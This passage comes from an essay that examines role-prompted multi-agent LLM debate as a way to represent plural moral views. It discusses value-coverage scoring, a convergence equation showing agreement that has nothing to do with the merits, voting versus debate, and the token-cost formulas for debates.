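A program computes the value-coverage score by checking how many of a situation's listed values, rights and duties the final answer implies. For an abortion to save the mother's life, the list includes preservation of life and the right to bodily autonomy. The role prompts had an advantage on this score because they told the small model to name two or three moral values and the relevant rights or duties. When Qwen2.5-7B was the main model, coverage rose from 32.4% to 38.0% with one character and to 44.3% with six, so nearly half the improvement came without any variety among the characters.

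A high score shows that an answer mentions many values, not that it represents anyone faithfully. In one published example, about refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for political reasons, the characters include a "Libertarian Resistor" and a "Civil Libertarian Protester". In the final answer, the first balances bodily autonomy against public health, the second puts public safety above dissent, and all six characters end up criticising the refusal. The answer covers autonomy, but many libertarians would say that neither character makes the libertarian case.

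Two of the paper's co-authors also judged which answer in each of 100 pairs better reflected pluralistic values, and they mostly chose the role-prompted answer over the unmodified model's. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness to a tradition either.

### From correct answers to moral disagreement

When a question has a right answer, participants succeed by agreeing on it. A moral panel may succeed by still disagreeing at the end, if each voice has understood the others' arguments and has good grounds for rejecting them. An equation in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper helps show why this matters. It describes how discussion changes the share of participants with the right answer, but it works just as well for the share p of voices that would allow the doctor to lie. Suppose that in each round a fraction u of the voices forbidding the lie switch to allowing it, and a fraction v switch the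 other way:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+u\,(1-p_t)-v\,p_t$$

If u and v stay constant, at least one is above zero and they add up to no more than 1, the share moves toward u/(u + v), wherever it started. With u at 30% and v at 10%, that is 75%. On average, a panel that starts with 20% in favour of the lie reaches 63% after three rounds, and one that starts unanimously in favour falls to 80%. We could say whether this movement was an improvement on an exam question, but on the doctor's question we would know only that the panel's original make-up mattered less and less. Real voices won't switch at constant rates, and a firmly instructed Kantian may hardly switch at all, but the example shows that a steady movement toward agreement can have nothing to do with the merits.

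Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% of the failures to participants reinforcing each other's false assumptions. They could identify the failures because they had the right answers. A moral debate that went the same way would look like successful deliberation. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities, but this counts in their favour only because those majorities were wrong. If a mixed panel's majority forbade the lie and was then overturned, nobody could score the change as a correction.

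The advantage of voting over debate doesn't carry over to a moral panel. A vote of nine works because all nine answers are attempts at the same task, and independent mistakes tend to be outnumbered. When a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree, a vote mainly reflects how many panelists each side has. It also leaves out replies the committee may want to read, such as the Catholic's answer to the utilitarian's objection.

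The accuracy penalty for roles also does not apply directly, because a prompt that lowers a model's quiz scores could still make it better at arguing from a Kantian position. The penalty may matter indirectly, since small models in a role may make more factual mistakes, and a false claim about what a sedative does weakens an argument in any tradition. A designer could reduce this risk by having a model without a role establish the medical facts and giving every voice the same summary.

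The extra cost does carry over, since it comes from rereading speeches and not from their subject. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the same number of copies reconsidering alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate with K voices and T rounds, if each voice reads its prompt and the others' latest speeches:

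$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K\,(K-1)\,r$$

Here r is the length of a speech divided by the combined length of the prompt and the speech. With a 400-token prompt and 600-token speeches, r is 0.6. Six voices debating for three rounds write 18 speeches, but the debate uses as many tokens as 54 independent answers. Adding voices increases token use quickly because each voice has to read all the others' speeches.

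Costa and colleagues showed that roles can change moral ratings a great deal. But since more varied roles don't increase disagreement, choosing roles with very different descriptions doesn't guarantee very different answers. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a libertarian, a faith leader, a healthcare executive, an environmental philosopher and two others all rated infectious disease as a very big problem. They may all be right, but we can't tell from their answers to this question whether the panel has more than one outlook.

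Ferreira and colleagues' list already includes a Kantian and a utilitarian. A researcher could ask both roles the doctor's question several times, and do the same with the same models without a role. If the two roles failed this test of distinctness, their very different descriptions would have added nothing to the panel's disagreement.
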